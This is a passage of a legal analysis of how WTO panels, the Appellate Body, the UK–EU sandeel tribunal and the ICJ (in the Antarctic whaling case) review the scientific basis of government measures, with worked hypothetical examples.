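The panel's members could not evaluate the data themselves, so they asked scientists and adopted the answers that seemed best. The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel should have reviewed the state's risk assessment instead of assessing the risk itself. A panel should decide whether the state's assessment is "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", and so "objectively justifiable", not whether it is correct.

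In paragraph 591 of its report, the Appellate Body turned this into a sequence of steps:

1. The panel identifies the scientific basis of the measure. This may be a minority view.
2. It verifies that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source. Other scientists need not agree with it, but it must have enough rigour to be "legitimate science according to the standards of the relevant scientific community".
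3. It assesses whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, which means asking whether the evidence sufficiently supports the particular conclusions that the assessors drew from it.
4. It determines whether the results "sufficiently warrant" the measure. This is the rational-relationship test from *EC–Hormones*.

The panel may consult experts at every step, but it may not ask them whether they would have done the assessment the same way and reached the same conclusions.

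Suppose a government bans imported dried figs because of a toxin made by mould. Its assessors rely on one rat study from a university laboratory. The rats suffered kidney damage at 50 milligrams of the toxin per kilogram of body weight a day, but not at 5. Most toxicologists doubt that the toxin harms people, but they accept the study's methods as sound. A child who often eats figs takes in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. The assessors conclude that figs endanger children's kidneys.

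A panel can easily identify the scientific basis, and the laboratory is a respected and qualified source even though most of the field disagrees with it. The ban also fits the assessors' conclusion, because keeping figs out would be reasonable if they did endanger children. But the reasoning fails because the child's dose is 500 times lower than the dose that left the rats unharmed, and the assessors do not explain why it would cause harm. They could have filled this gap with evidence that the toxin accumulates in the body over years, or that children are far more sensitive than rats. The panel can find that the assessors' evidence does not support their conclusion without deciding whether figs are safe.

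### Why the Appellate Body reversed the panel

The Appellate Body thought the panel should have started by reading the EC's assessment, identified the studies behind it and then asked the experts about those studies. Instead, the panel had surveyed the experts' own opinions on whether oestradiol damages DNA. The EC's committee had cited several studies on that question, but the panel did not mention them in its analysis.

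The panel had also quoted testimony that helped the EC without explaining why it made no difference. Guttenplan had told the panel that the EC had done "a thorough job" of identifying the potential for harm from oestradiol in treated meat. He called the evidence of actual harm weak but said the potential for harm "seems reasonable", and the treaty requires only potential here. The panel had to explain why it discounted this testimony because the EC was entitled to rely on a minority scientific view.

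The panel noted that Boobis, Guttenplan and a third expert, Dr Boisseau, saw no appreciable risk of cancer from the residues. The Appellate Body replied that it was not the job of the panel or its experts to decide whether there was an appreciable risk.

The Appellate Body reversed the ruling on oestradiol for these reasons and others, including the panel's reliance on two experts whose independence was in doubt. It concluded that it could not apply the right test itself, because the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the parties contested too many of the facts. Since it also could not send the case back, it made no finding on whether the EC's permanent ban on oestradiol was lawful, ten years after the ruling against the ban in *EC–Hormones*.

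### What the EC gained

The EC had again asked for a lenient standard that required only a "reasonable scientific basis". The Appellate Body recalled that it had rejected a "deferential reasonableness standard" in 1998. Yet the steps it set out in 2008 gave the EC much of what it wanted. A panel must accept science that most experts reject, provided it is reputable, and may not replace the state's conclusion with one it finds more convincing.

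The 2008 ruling also weakens the suggestion in paragraph 198 of *EC–Hormones* that a minority opinion must "overturn" the majority's conclusions. When the Appellate Body set out the steps, it cited paragraphs 193 and 194 of that report but not paragraph 198. It also held that a panel should not decide whether an assessment complies by following the majority of its experts.

The Appellate Body's test differs from the one the EC requested mainly because it checks the reasoning. The EC wanted the panel to ask whether the EC's determination had "any reputable support within the relevant scientific community". In the fig example, the government could probably find a reputable toxicologist who shared its conclusion. Under the Appellate Body's test, it would still lose if its assessors had not explained how they drew conclusions about children from the rat data.

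### Expert judgement in Australia–Apples

The next assessment to reach the Appellate Body depended heavily on experts' estimates. Australia had imposed 16 requirements on apples from New Zealand, most of them to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, and the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly. *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)* (Schropp, 2012) describes the assessment as "riddled with scientific uncertainty" and says its quality and reliability were the main point of contention.

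The risk assessment divided the danger into small events, according to the WTO Appellate Body's 2010 report. It estimated probabilities for eight steps in importing an apple, such as the probability that the source orchard has the disease or that clean fruit picks it up in the packing house. It combined these steps into ten scenarios for how an apple could become infected or infested. It also estimated the chance that a pest would reach a suitable plant in Australia, establish itself and spread. From these estimates it calculated a yearly probability, translated that into a verbal rating and combined the result with a rating of the damage the pest could do.

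Where the evidence was uncertain, the assessors chose values by expert judgement. If they could name a most likely value, they used a distribution that peaks there; otherwise, they treated every value in a range as equally likely and took the average.

Taking the average of a range can inflate a very small risk. Suppose officials know only that the chance of an infected apple passing the disease to a tree is between zero and one in a million. If they use the average, one in two million, and the true chance is one in a billion, their estimate is 500 times too high. For 100 million infected apples, they would expect 50 transmissions when the correct figure is 0.1.

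The panel examined the estimates one by one. For fire blight, it found that the estimates for four of the eight importation steps lacked sufficient support in the evidence the officials had relied on. One was the estimate that the bacterium is always present in the source orchards. The panel reasoned that if some of the individual figures were questionable, so was the total. It also found flaws in the method that magnified the estimated risk.

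The officials had described insects feeding on a discarded apple and carrying the bacteria to a tree. The panel accepted that nobody could completely dismiss this, but said the probability assigned to it should reflect that it was extremely unlikely. On the midge, the panel thought the officials had not properly accounted for parasites, the Australian climate and the insect's life cycle. Adult midges emerge over a long period but live only briefly, so two of them are less likely to meet and mate.

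Australia argued on appeal that the apples panel had ignored helpful testimony, as the hormones panel had done. The WTO Appellate Body held that the apples panel had applied the correct standard of review. In its view, the hormones panel's error was broader, because it had in effect used its experts to make its own risk assessment and had relied on the majority view. The apples panel had used its experts to review Australia's assessment. It did not have to discuss everything they said, and leaving out one statement by one expert would rarely, if ever, invalidate a panel's work.

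The missing statements were also less helpful than Australia claimed. Dr Deckers had told the panel at a hearing that he did not feel the importation steps were exaggerated, but he had written earlier that the officials had overestimated three of them. The Appellate Body thought that at the hearing he probably meant the other steps, which the experts had already accepted.

Officials may use judgement where data are lacking, but a panel can examine the figures they choose. Officials need to show how the available evidence led them to each important figure, because a panel that finds several figures unsupported may reject the whole assessment.

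Australia lost the salmon case because its officials were too vague about likelihood. In the apples case they assigned numbers to the separate steps, and lost because too many of the numbers lacked support. The treaty permits estimates in either words or numbers. A careful verbal estimate could be easier to defend than a precise figure that nobody can derive from the evidence, but it would be a mistake for a government to return to vague statements of possibility.

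### Whether the apples ruling narrowed the hormones ruling

One way to read these cases together is that the Appellate Body adopted a more deferential and more procedural standard in 2008, under which panels review how a government reached its conclusion but not the conclusion itself, and then partly reversed this in 2010. After *Australia–Apples*, a panel can examine an assessment estimate by estimate, and a government that used respectable science throughout may still lose because of a few weak intermediate steps.

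The other reading is that the test never changed. In 2008 the Appellate Body had already told panels to check whether the evidence supports an assessment's "particular conclusions", and the apples panel applied that instruction to an assessment that contained many of them. On this view, the Appellate Body in both cases gave governments wide latitude in choosing which scientists to rely on, but was strict about whether the governments' conclusions followed from those scientists' work.

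The second reading fits the text of the rulings better, but the first describes their practical effect well. Almost any long assessment contains some estimates with little support, so a panel that may examine each one has considerable power, even if it never disputes the underlying science.

Reviewers also find it hard to assess reasoning without forming a view of the right answer. When Deckers told the apples panel that Australia had overestimated three steps, he presumably had lower values in mind. Asking experts whether an estimate is too high comes close to asking what they would have estimated, which the Appellate Body had ruled out in 2008. A panel can reduce the problem by asking experts to identify any gap between the evidence and the figure, but an expert who thinks the figure is wrong will find a gap more quickly than one who thinks it is right.

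Governments' views on deference have also depended on their own position in disputes. In the 2008 hormones case, Australia, as a third party, urged the WTO Appellate Body to require "considerable deference" to national assessments, while New Zealand defended the panel's thorough review. Two years later, in the apples case, Australia needed deference for its own risk assessment, which New Zealand was challenging.

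Panels have continued to review risk assessments since the Appellate Body stopped hearing cases. In April 2022 a WTO panel ruled against Costa Rica's restrictions on fresh avocados from Mexico. In December 2024 a panel under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada ruled against Mexico's limits on genetically engineered maize. Each panel found that the government had not based its measures on a proper risk assessment.

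### Whether tribunals should judge the science at all

A more radical objection is that tribunals should not review whether scientific evidence is adequate at all. Trade lawyers are poorly placed to do it, and the question is partly political, since a government that fears a risk more may reasonably act on weaker evidence. A tribunal that decides how much evidence is enough also decides, to some extent, how cautious the government may be.

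Supporters of this view can point out that other rules prohibit protectionism. Australia kept out Canadian salmon but admitted live ornamental fish and bait herring, which could carry some of the same diseases. The WTO Appellate Body upheld a finding that this difference in treatment resulted in a disguised restriction on trade, which violated Article 5.5. That finding did not depend on whether Australia's 1996 report was a good risk assessment.

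However, the rule against inconsistent treatment would not cover a ban that a government applies evenly but without evidence. If a state banned a harmless food additive in foreign and domestic products alike, a tribunal that never looked at the science would have little reason to object. Total deference would also make the duty in Article 5.1 almost meaningless, because any document titled "risk assessment" would satisfy it. The comparison with herring also required some science, since the panel had to establish that the other fish could carry the same diseases as salmon.

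## Incomplete evidence: provisional measures and "best available" science

In the salmon, hormones and apples disputes, WTO tribunals reviewed assessments that governments had already made. Sometimes nobody can make one yet, because a pest is new or the right studies do not exist. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a government act provisionally in that situation while it looks for more evidence. Other treaties require governments to use the "best available" science, which may still be poor.

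### Four conditions for a provisional measure

The Appellate Body set out the conditions of Article 5.7 in 1999, in *Japan–Agricultural Products II*. Japan banned several American fruits that can carry the codling moth, a pest it did not have. It would admit a fruit once exporters had proved that a treatment such as fumigation killed the moth, but it required new tests for each variety of the fruit. Japan argued that varieties might respond differently to treatment. In case that argument failed, it also argued that the testing requirement was a provisional measure.

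The Appellate Body read Article 5.7 as setting four requirements: insufficient evidence, a measure based on the information available, a search for more information, and a review within a reasonable time. A government that fails any one of them loses the article's protection. Japan failed the last two. The treaty does not list the information a government must look for, but the Appellate Body held that the information must help assess the risk. Japan justified its rule on the ground that differences between varieties changed the effect of the treatment, but it had not gathered information on whether they did.

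The Appellate Body said that a "reasonable period" depends on the circumstances of the case, including how hard it is to get the missing information. Japan could have obtained that information relatively easily, and it had already taken too long to complete its review, even though the duty to review had existed only since 1995.

This gives a government more time when its scientific problem is hard. The drawback is that nobody can say in advance when a provisional measure must end, whereas the whaling moratorium had a set date for review. A government that does honest research and finds nothing conclusive might keep its measure for many years.

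### The precautionary principle

The EC told the panel in *EC–Hormones* that it was not relying on Article 5.7. It probably did not want to describe a permanent ban as provisional and take on the duties that follow. It relied instead on the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before science has proved it. The EC argued that this was already a rule of customary international law, or at least a general principle of law. It said the principle meant that, for a risk assessment, scientists around the world need not all agree on whether a risk exists or how large it is. The United States replied that precaution was more an "approach" than a principle. Canada thought it was an emerging principle that might become law.

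The WTO Appellate Body declined to decide who was right, calling a decision "unnecessary, and probably imprudent." It noted that the International Court of Justice, in a recent case about dams on the Danube, had discussed new environmental norms without naming precaution as one of them.

In *EC – Hormones*, the WTO Appellate Body explained that the SPS Agreement does not make the precautionary principle an excuse for breaking its other rules. Article 5.7 reflects the principle, as do the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognize the right to exceed international standards. A panel deciding whether evidence is "sufficient" should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act prudently when the harm could be irreversible, such as death. But without a clear instruction in the text, the principle does not free a panel from the normal rules of treaty interpretation, and it could not override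 Articles 5.1 and 5.2.

A government can therefore use precaution to argue about how much evidence is enough, but not to argue that it needs no risk assessment. The remark about irreversible harm could help a government in a close case, since a panel might accept weaker evidence for a fatal disease than for a blemish on fruit, although the Appellate Body did not say how much weaker.

### Insufficient evidence and uncertain evidence

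In *Japan–Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body ruled that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough for Article 5.7. Some uncertainty remains in almost every field of science, so governments could otherwise call nearly any measure provisional and avoid Article 5.1.

Japan feared fire blight, the bacterial disease that Australia later tried to keep out. It admitted American apples only from disease-free orchards surrounded by buffer zones. Inspectors had to check the orchards three times a year, and packers had to disinfect the fruit with chlorine. The panel found that mature apples without symptoms posed a negligible risk of spreading the disease, and that Japan was maintaining its measure without sufficient scientific evidence. The Appellate Body upheld that ruling.

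Japan had argued in the alternative that its measure was provisional. It said that Article 5.7 covers "unresolved uncertainty", in which scientists have studied a risk extensively but doubts remain, as well as new risks that they have barely studied. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate quantitative or qualitative risk assessment. The panel had pointed to scientific studies and practical experience of fire blight going back some 200 years, and most of this evidence indicated that the risk from apples was negligible. Japan therefore could not claim that the evidence was insufficient for an assessment.

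Suppose inspectors find an unknown beetle in imported timber. Nobody knows which trees it eats or whether it survives the winter, so nobody can estimate how likely it is to spread, and Article 5.7 applies. If the timber instead carries a fungus that foresters have studied for decades, they can assess the risk even though they disagree over whether it kills one tree in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The government may still restrict the timber, and may follow the more pessimistic scientists, but it has to defend the restriction under Article 5.1.

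The Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 can apply even when many studies exist, if they have not produced reliable or conclusive results. This is sensible, but it makes the boundary between insufficient evidence and uncertainty less clear, because uncertainty is sometimes the reason an assessment is impossible. A panel may then need scientific advice just to decide which article applies.

A WTO panel reached a similar result in 2006, in *EC–Biotech*. Six EU member states had banned genetically modified products that the EU had approved. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed these products and kept their conclusions after reviewing the national governments' objections. The panel reasoned that the evidence must have been sufficient for an assessment, since the committees had made one. The national bans therefore fell outside Article 5.7 and also breached Article 5.1.

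### When settled science becomes insufficient again

Evidence that was once enough to assess a risk may later prove insufficient. The EC made this argument in *Continued Suspension*, the second hormones case, to defend its provisional ban on five hormones. JECFA had already evaluated them, but the EC said newer research had exposed gaps in the older work.

The panel accepted that sufficient evidence can become insufficient, but it required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called the fundamentals of earlier knowledge into question. In 2008, the WTO Appellate Body found this test too inflexible. In its view, a government may act provisionally if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment, even if the new evidence does not overturn earlier findings.

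Suppose food agencies have approved a preservative because adult rats tolerated large doses. A respected laboratory then finds that much smaller doses harm newborn rats. The old studies may still be correct about adults, but a government can no longer rely on them to judge whether the preservative is safe for babies. The panel's test might have made the government wait for several more studies, but under the Appellate Body's test it could restrict the preservative while scientists investigate.

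A low threshold could let governments reopen any question with one alarming paper. The Appellate Body's test limits this by requiring that the paper come from a reputable source and weaken the basis of the existing assessment, so a scientist's mere disagreement with the result would not be enough. The government must also keep seeking information and reviewing the measure. If later studies of the preservative show that babies are safe, the government must lift the restriction.

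The Appellate Body also held, contrary to the panel, that a government's chosen level of protection can affect whether the evidence is sufficient. A government that wants more protection than an international standard gives may have to ask questions that the research behind the standard did not cover, but it must answer them with the same rigour. The existence of an international standard does not prove that the evidence is sufficient for every government.

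The Appellate Body reversed the panel's ruling on the five hormones but, as with oestradiol, could not complete the analysis itself. The EC therefore never received a ruling on whether its new evidence met the test.

### "Best available" advice in the sandeel arbitration

Treaties on the sea often call for governments to use the best available evidence instead of setting a standard for sufficient evidence. An arbitral tribunal examined such a clause in 2025, in a dispute between the EU and the United Kingdom over sandeels. These are small, eel-like fish that seabirds, marine mammals and larger fish eat, and that Danish factories process into fishmeal and oil. The UK banned fishing for them in the English waters of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters from 26 March 2024.

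The EU challenged the ban under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which governs its relations with the UK after Brexit. It was the first dispute under the agreement to reach a full hearing, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025). One of the three arbitrators, David Unterhalter, had presided over the appeal in *Continued Suspension*.

The agreement requires each side to base its fisheries measures on the "best available scientific advice", principally that of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), the tribunal interpreted each part of the phrase separately. Both governments agreed that "based on" requires a rational or objective relationship between the measure and the advice, but does not require the measure to conform to the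 advice. The Appellate Body applied almost the same test in *EC–Hormones*.

The UK did not want the tribunal to define "scientific advice", pointing out that the International Court of Justice had declined to define scientific research in the whaling case. The tribunal thought it needed some definition, and held that scientific advice must be objective, transparent, evidence-based and methodologically rigorous within a scientific discipline. Advice from national bodies can qualify, even though the agreement gives ICES the leading role.

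"Best" means the best of the advice available. The tribunal read "available" more strictly than the UK had first proposed, to include advice that a government could reasonably have obtained when it took the decision, as well as advice that already existed. A minister therefore cannot ignore an obvious question and then say that nobody had answered it. Article 5.7 requires a government to look for missing information after it acts, while the tribunal's reading requires some of that search before the decision.

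A complainant can challenge the advice by producing better advice, or better evidence that would have led to better advice. The UK argued that a complainant must always bring its own scientific evidence, but the tribunal held that a complainant may instead show that the advice itself is "irredeemably flawed". Under the UK's rule, the EU would have had to build its own model of the North Sea to show that the UK's model was bad.

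### The disputed model

Three public bodies, Natural England, Cefas and the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, had advised on the English closure. Their advice combined a review of the scientific literature with a computer model of how North Sea species feed on each other. Scientists had built the model over six years and published it in 2007, and an ICES working group had approved an updated version in 2015. The advisers added data up to 2020 and predicted that closing UK waters would raise the total weight of seabirds by 7% in around ten years.

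To make this prediction, they needed to know how much sandeel fishing the closure would stop. From landings by EU and British boats between 2003 and 2020, they estimated that 58% of the fishing took place in UK waters. The EU objected that this left out Norwegian boats, and put the correct share at 39%. The UK replied that no public data showed where the Norwegians had fished.

Suppose EU and British boats catch 100 tonnes of fish, 58 of them in UK waters, and Norwegian boats catch another 40. If the Norwegians catch all their fish elsewhere, the share caught in UK waters is 58 out of 140 tonnes, or about 41%. If they catch 10 tonnes in UK waters, the share is 68 out of 140, or about 49%. Leaving out Norway gives 58%, which is too high in both cases, but nobody can say by how much without knowing where the Norwegian boats fished.

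The tribunal could not work out how the EU had reached 39%, or why the advisers had not used other ICES data that would have included Norwegian catches. It doubted the rigour of their method and thought they had probably overestimated the benefits. But the advisers had also run the model with a share of 38%, and the total weight of seabirds still rose by 4%. The tribunal concluded that the error was not serious enough to disqualify the advice.

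The EU also criticised the model for treating all sandeels as one group, although kittiwakes with chicks often eat young fish and the boats catch older ones. The tribunal accepted that such differences existed but found no data in a form that the advisers could reasonably have used to rebuild the model. The EU further criticised the advisers for adding together the results for diving and surface-feeding birds, which the model calculated separately. The tribunal found this hard to understand, but combining the results did not change the total.

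The EU's most important objection was that the model spread predators evenly across the North Sea. Birds that never feed in an area gain little from closing it. Software for modelling locations had existed since 2013, and Cefas had co-written a paper describing it. The UK answered that the software needed extensive data on habitats, temperatures and migration, as well as a new round of testing. The tribunal held that the EU had not shown these data were available for the North Sea.

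The tribunal reasoned that critics can always find flaws in an ecosystem model, and that disqualifying advice for that reason would deprive governments of a useful tool. It held that the English advice as a whole was the best the UK could reasonably have obtained. The Scottish government had relied on a literature review without a model, and the EU accepted that review as the best available advice.

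The EU also argued that neither body of advice supported closing such a large area. It said the only birds certain to benefit were chick-rearing kittiwakes, which cannot fly far to feed. The tribunal read the advice more broadly, because the advice also described benefits for other seabirds, marine mammals and the sandeels themselves. It found an objective relationship between the advice and both closures, and dismissed the EU's scientific claim.

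This is a lenient standard for a government that asks competent advisers and admits what those advisers do not know. The tribunal accepted a prediction it thought was too high, partly because the literature supported the same general conclusion and ministers had known that the forecast was uncertain. The closure would have been harder to defend if the 7% figure had been the only evidence.

As a fallback, the UK relied on the precautionary approach, under which a lack of adequate scientific information does not justify postponing conservation measures. The agreement requires both sides to have regard to this approach. The tribunal said that it can apply when information is uncertain as well as when it is insufficient, so it is wider than Article 5.7 as interpreted in *Japan–Apples*. The EU argued that a government could not use precaution to justify a measure if it had failed to obtain available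 advice. The UK conceded that a government could not do so in good faith if it had deliberately decided not to seek readily available information. The tribunal left the broader question open because the UK's advice had passed the "best available" test.

### The separate finding on proportionality

The UK nevertheless lost part of the case. The agreement also requires each side to have regard to the principle of applying proportionate measures. The tribunal held that this did not oblige the UK to choose a measure whose benefits exceeded its costs, but ministers had to consider the important factors on both sides and address them in their reasoning. The tribunal would check that they had done so but would not redo the weighing itself.

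In the agreement, the two sides had promised each other's boats full access to their waters until 30 June 2026, to give the industry stability. The closure took away the EU's access to sandeels more than two years early. The papers on which British ministers based their decision included an estimate that the closure would cost EU boats £41.2 million a year in revenue. But the papers mentioned access in only one paragraph, which denied any breach. They contained no assessment of the value of the promised stability, or of what would be gained and lost by delaying the closure.

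The tribunal therefore ruled that the English closure breached the agreement. It dismissed the same claim against the Scottish closure, which a different government had made based on different documents. The tribunal was unanimous on every point, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025). The UK government promised to work in good faith to comply.

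A government can thus have good enough science and still lose because it overlooked something non-scientific. The tribunal found that the advisers probably overstated the benefit to seabirds, but said that such an error does not by itself make a measure disproportionate. The failure to consider the EU's rights was more serious because it left one side of the comparison incomplete.

### The climate opinions

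Two international courts have also used the phrase "best available science" in advisory opinions on climate change. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its opinion in May 2024. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take all necessary measures against marine pollution, and the tribunal held that this pollution includes greenhouse gas emissions. It said states should determine these measures objectively, taking account of the best available science, which on this subject comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

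The judges added that science alone does not determine which measures are necessary, because states must also weigh other relevant factors. The UK cited this passage in the sandeel case, where both sides accepted that a government may weigh such factors together with scientific advice.

In July 2025, three months after the sandeel ruling, the International Court of Justice also treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. Both courts said that a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse a state from acting to prevent serious harm.

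The judges in these opinions had an easier task than the sandeel arbitrators. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, and the states in the ICJ proceedings broadly accepted the IPCC's findings, so the Court did not have to choose between rival experts. The opinions therefore offer little guidance for cases where no such body exists or its members are divided. The sandeel ruling is more useful in such cases because it sets out the qualities that advice must have, whoever produces it.

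## Whaling in the Antarctic: the test of objective reasonableness

Japan used science to defend whaling, whereas governments in the food and fisheries cases used it to defend restrictions. Article VIII of the whaling convention exempts whaling "for purposes of scientific research" from the moratorium, so the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Japan's whalers were killing whales for research. It ruled against Japan, largely because Japan's figures were inconsistent with one another.

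### Japan's second Antarctic programme

Japan's first Antarctic programme, JARPA, ran for 18 years from the 1987–88 season. Its whalers killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales, with yearly targets of 300 at first and about 400 later. Minkes are among the smallest baleen whales, with adults weighing 8 to 10 tons.

Australia's case concerned the successor programme, JARPA II. In November 2005 Japan issued the programme's first permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a government-supervised foundation. The research plan raised the yearly target for minkes to 850, plus or minus 10%, and added targets of 50 humpbacks and 50 fin whales.

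The plan had four objectives: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, to model competition among whale species, to track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and to improve the procedure for managing minke stocks. The second objective was based on the idea that earlier whalers had killed so many large whales that krill became plentiful and minkes multiplied. As fin and humpback whales recovered, minkes would face more competition for food. Modeling this competition requires data on several species, and that requirement later became a problem for Japan.

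The ships followed lines that scientists had drawn across the research area. If the crew met a lone whale of a target species within three nautical miles of the line, they killed it. If they met a school, they took two whales at random. Researchers used the ear plugs to estimate age, the stomach contents to study diet and the blubber to measure how well the whales were feeding.

Australia called the programme commercial whaling in disguise. New Zealand intervened to argue about the meaning of the treaty, without becoming a party to the case. The International Court of Justice held hearings from 26 June to 16 July 2013 and gave judgment on 31 March 2014.

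### The two questions

Japan at first argued that the state issuing a permit was in the best position to evaluate the research, and that the Court could intervene only if the decision to issue it was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan agreed with Australia and New Zealand that the decision must be "objectively reasonable".

The International Court of Justice held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that the purpose of the whaling "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Whaling falls under Article VIII only if it meets two conditions the Court set out in paragraph 67: the programme must involve scientific research, and, in its use of lethal methods, its design and implementation must be reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives.

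The Court called this standard objective because it does not depend on what officials intended. A judge compares the plan, the calculations and the catches with the stated aims. If the research objectives justify the whole programme, it does not matter that some officials also hope to preserve the whaling industry. But a government may not kill more whales than its objectives reasonably require, whether to serve another policy or to pay for the research. The Court also expected the government that issued the permits to explain the objective basis for its decision.

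The Court decided only whether these permits fell within Article VIII. It knew that governments disagree about whether anyone should hunt whales, but it declined to settle questions of scientific or whaling policy. It also would not judge the merit or importance of the research objectives, or ask whether the programme was the best way to achieve them.

The Court dealt quickly with the first question. Australia had argued that scientific research must have four characteristics, based mainly on the views of its expert Marc Mangel: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court thought these described well-conceived research rather than what the treaty meant by the term, but it offered no definition of its own. It found that JARPA II could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research, because scientific staff systematically collected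 and analysed data and the objectives matched categories in the Whaling Commission's guidelines. The outcome therefore depended on the second question.

Paragraph 88 lists seven factors that may help to answer it:

- the decision to use lethal methods
- the scale of the killing
- the way the researchers chose the sample sizes
- the gap between the targets and the actual catch
- the time frame
- the scientific output
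- coordination with related research

The Court took these factors from the parties' arguments. It did not say that the list was complete or how much each factor should count.

### The decision to kill, and how many

Both sides agreed that researchers cannot examine a whale's internal organs or stomach contents without killing it. The Court therefore found that lethal methods were not unreasonable in themselves, and asked whether Japan had considered using them less.

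When a judge asked what analysis Japan had done before setting its sample sizes, Japan cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 summarizing a disagreement within the Commission's Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began, that discussed the earlier programme. The paper also said that whale research was costly, so lethal methods that could recover the cost were "more desirable". This damaged Japan's case because the Court had ruled out extra killing to raise money.

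Japan said it had doubled the minke target because JARPA II was more ambitious than JARPA. The Court compared the two plans and found considerable overlap in their subjects, objectives and methods. Japan itself had described the research items and methods as "basically the same" when it explained why it still needed to kill whales.

Japan had also started JARPA II a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. Japan said that a pause would have interrupted the data. But it could have kept the data continuous by staying at JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales for a season or two. Instead, its whalers killed 853 in JARPA II's first season. The Court thought this gave weight to Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a break.

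### How the researchers reached 850

To choose a sample size, the researchers decided what to measure, how small a change they wanted to detect and how many years they would allow for detecting it. They then used a standard formula, which Australia accepted, to calculate how many whales they needed. The International Court of Justice reproduced one of their tables, on the share of mature female minkes that are pregnant. These are some of the yearly samples it gives if the share starts at 90%:

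| Yearly fall to detect | Whales per year, six-year study | Whales per year, 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the length of the study reduces the yearly sample to about an eighth, because a steady decline has more time to become visible and the researchers have more years of data. To detect a fall of 1.5% a year, they would have to kill a total of 3,978 whales in a six-year study, but 1,044 in a 12-year study.

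A government that wanted about 850 whales a year could therefore choose assumptions that required that number. Australia accused Japan of doing this. The Court said it could not tell whether one research period or rate of change was scientifically better than another, so it looked for the reasons behind Japan's choices. Japan's research plan gave reasons for only one of the six research items used to set the minke target. For the others, it did not consistently explain why the researchers wanted to detect a particular rate of change instead of one that would have needed fewer whales. Yet the choices consistently led to a sample of about 850.

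Lars Walløe, the expert called by Japan, thought the minke target was about the right size but conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. He also called the choice of six years "arbitrary". Japan gave more than one reason for that choice during the case and withdrew one.

The Court acknowledged that a lack of transparency does not prove a lack of scientific justification. But it held that the evidence should allow one to understand why a sample is reasonable compared with others "that would require killing far fewer whales". This pushes governments to explain their choices when they design a programme, since explanations first offered in court are likely to look improvised.

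The plans for the larger whales contained contradictions. Japan used a six-year period for minkes and a 12-year period for fin and humpback whales. It said it needed the larger minke sample to study competition among all three species, but when the programme came up for review after six years, it would have no statistically useful data on fin or humpback whales. The data might not have been useful even after 12 years, because Japan's scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each of these two species a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, and the plan provided for only 50 of each.

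Walløe, Japan's own expert, called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived north of the research area, and the ships could take only the smaller ones, so the researchers could not obtain a random sample. The judges could see these problems by comparing parts of Japan's plan with each other and listening to Walløe, without settling any dispute about whale biology.

### Why the missed targets counted against Japan

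After the first season, Japan never reached its targets:

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, then 505 and 551; 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13; about 450 a year on average |
| Fin | 50, after a trial phase with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons, 10 of them in the first |
| Humpback | 50, after a trial phase with a target of zero | None |

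Japan said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair. It blamed the low catch of fin whales on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and on its main ship, which could not haul larger whales aboard. For the minkes, it blamed sabotage and a fire on the ship. Australia argued that the fleet was catching fewer minkes because demand for whale meat had fallen. The Court accepted that sabotage could have reduced the minke catch in some seasons, but noted that the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described.

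A missed target proves little by itself, since field researchers often get smaller samples than they want. Japan hurt its case more by leaving its objectives and targets unchanged while telling the Court that smaller catches could still produce useful results if researchers took longer or accepted less accuracy. If that was true, the Court had reason to doubt that Japan had ever needed 850 minkes a year. Otherwise, the programme was failing and Japan should have revised it.

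Japan said it could improve its ecosystem models with data on fin and humpback whales collected by non-lethal methods. The Court replied that this suggested there was no strict scientific need to kill whales for that objective. Japan also caught almost no fin or humpback whales, which weakened its case for a larger minke sample because it had justified that sample by the need to study the three species together.

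One can defend Japan on this point, because a hospital that plans a drug trial with 850 patients and recruits 450 may still learn something, and it can publish the results without admitting that it never needed 850. The Court's inference would have been unfair after one or two bad seasons, but it was much stronger after seven, because Japan had had ample time to adjust the design. Japan also never refuted Mangel's opinion that a smaller catch could achieve nearly the same accuracy.

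The last three factors added less to the Court's finding. JARPA II had no end date, and the Court, citing the Commission's guidelines, said a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. By the time of the judgment, the whalers had killed about 3,600 minkes. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from seven and two whales and did not relate to the programme's objectives. It had also submitted eight papers to the Scientific Committee, but six were reports on the voyages. The Court accepted that the main results would come later but still found the output limited. It had also expected more cooperation with other institutions because the programme studied a whole ecosystem. Walløe said that cooperation with international projects would be difficult because scientists disagree about killing whales.

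### A finding without an accusation

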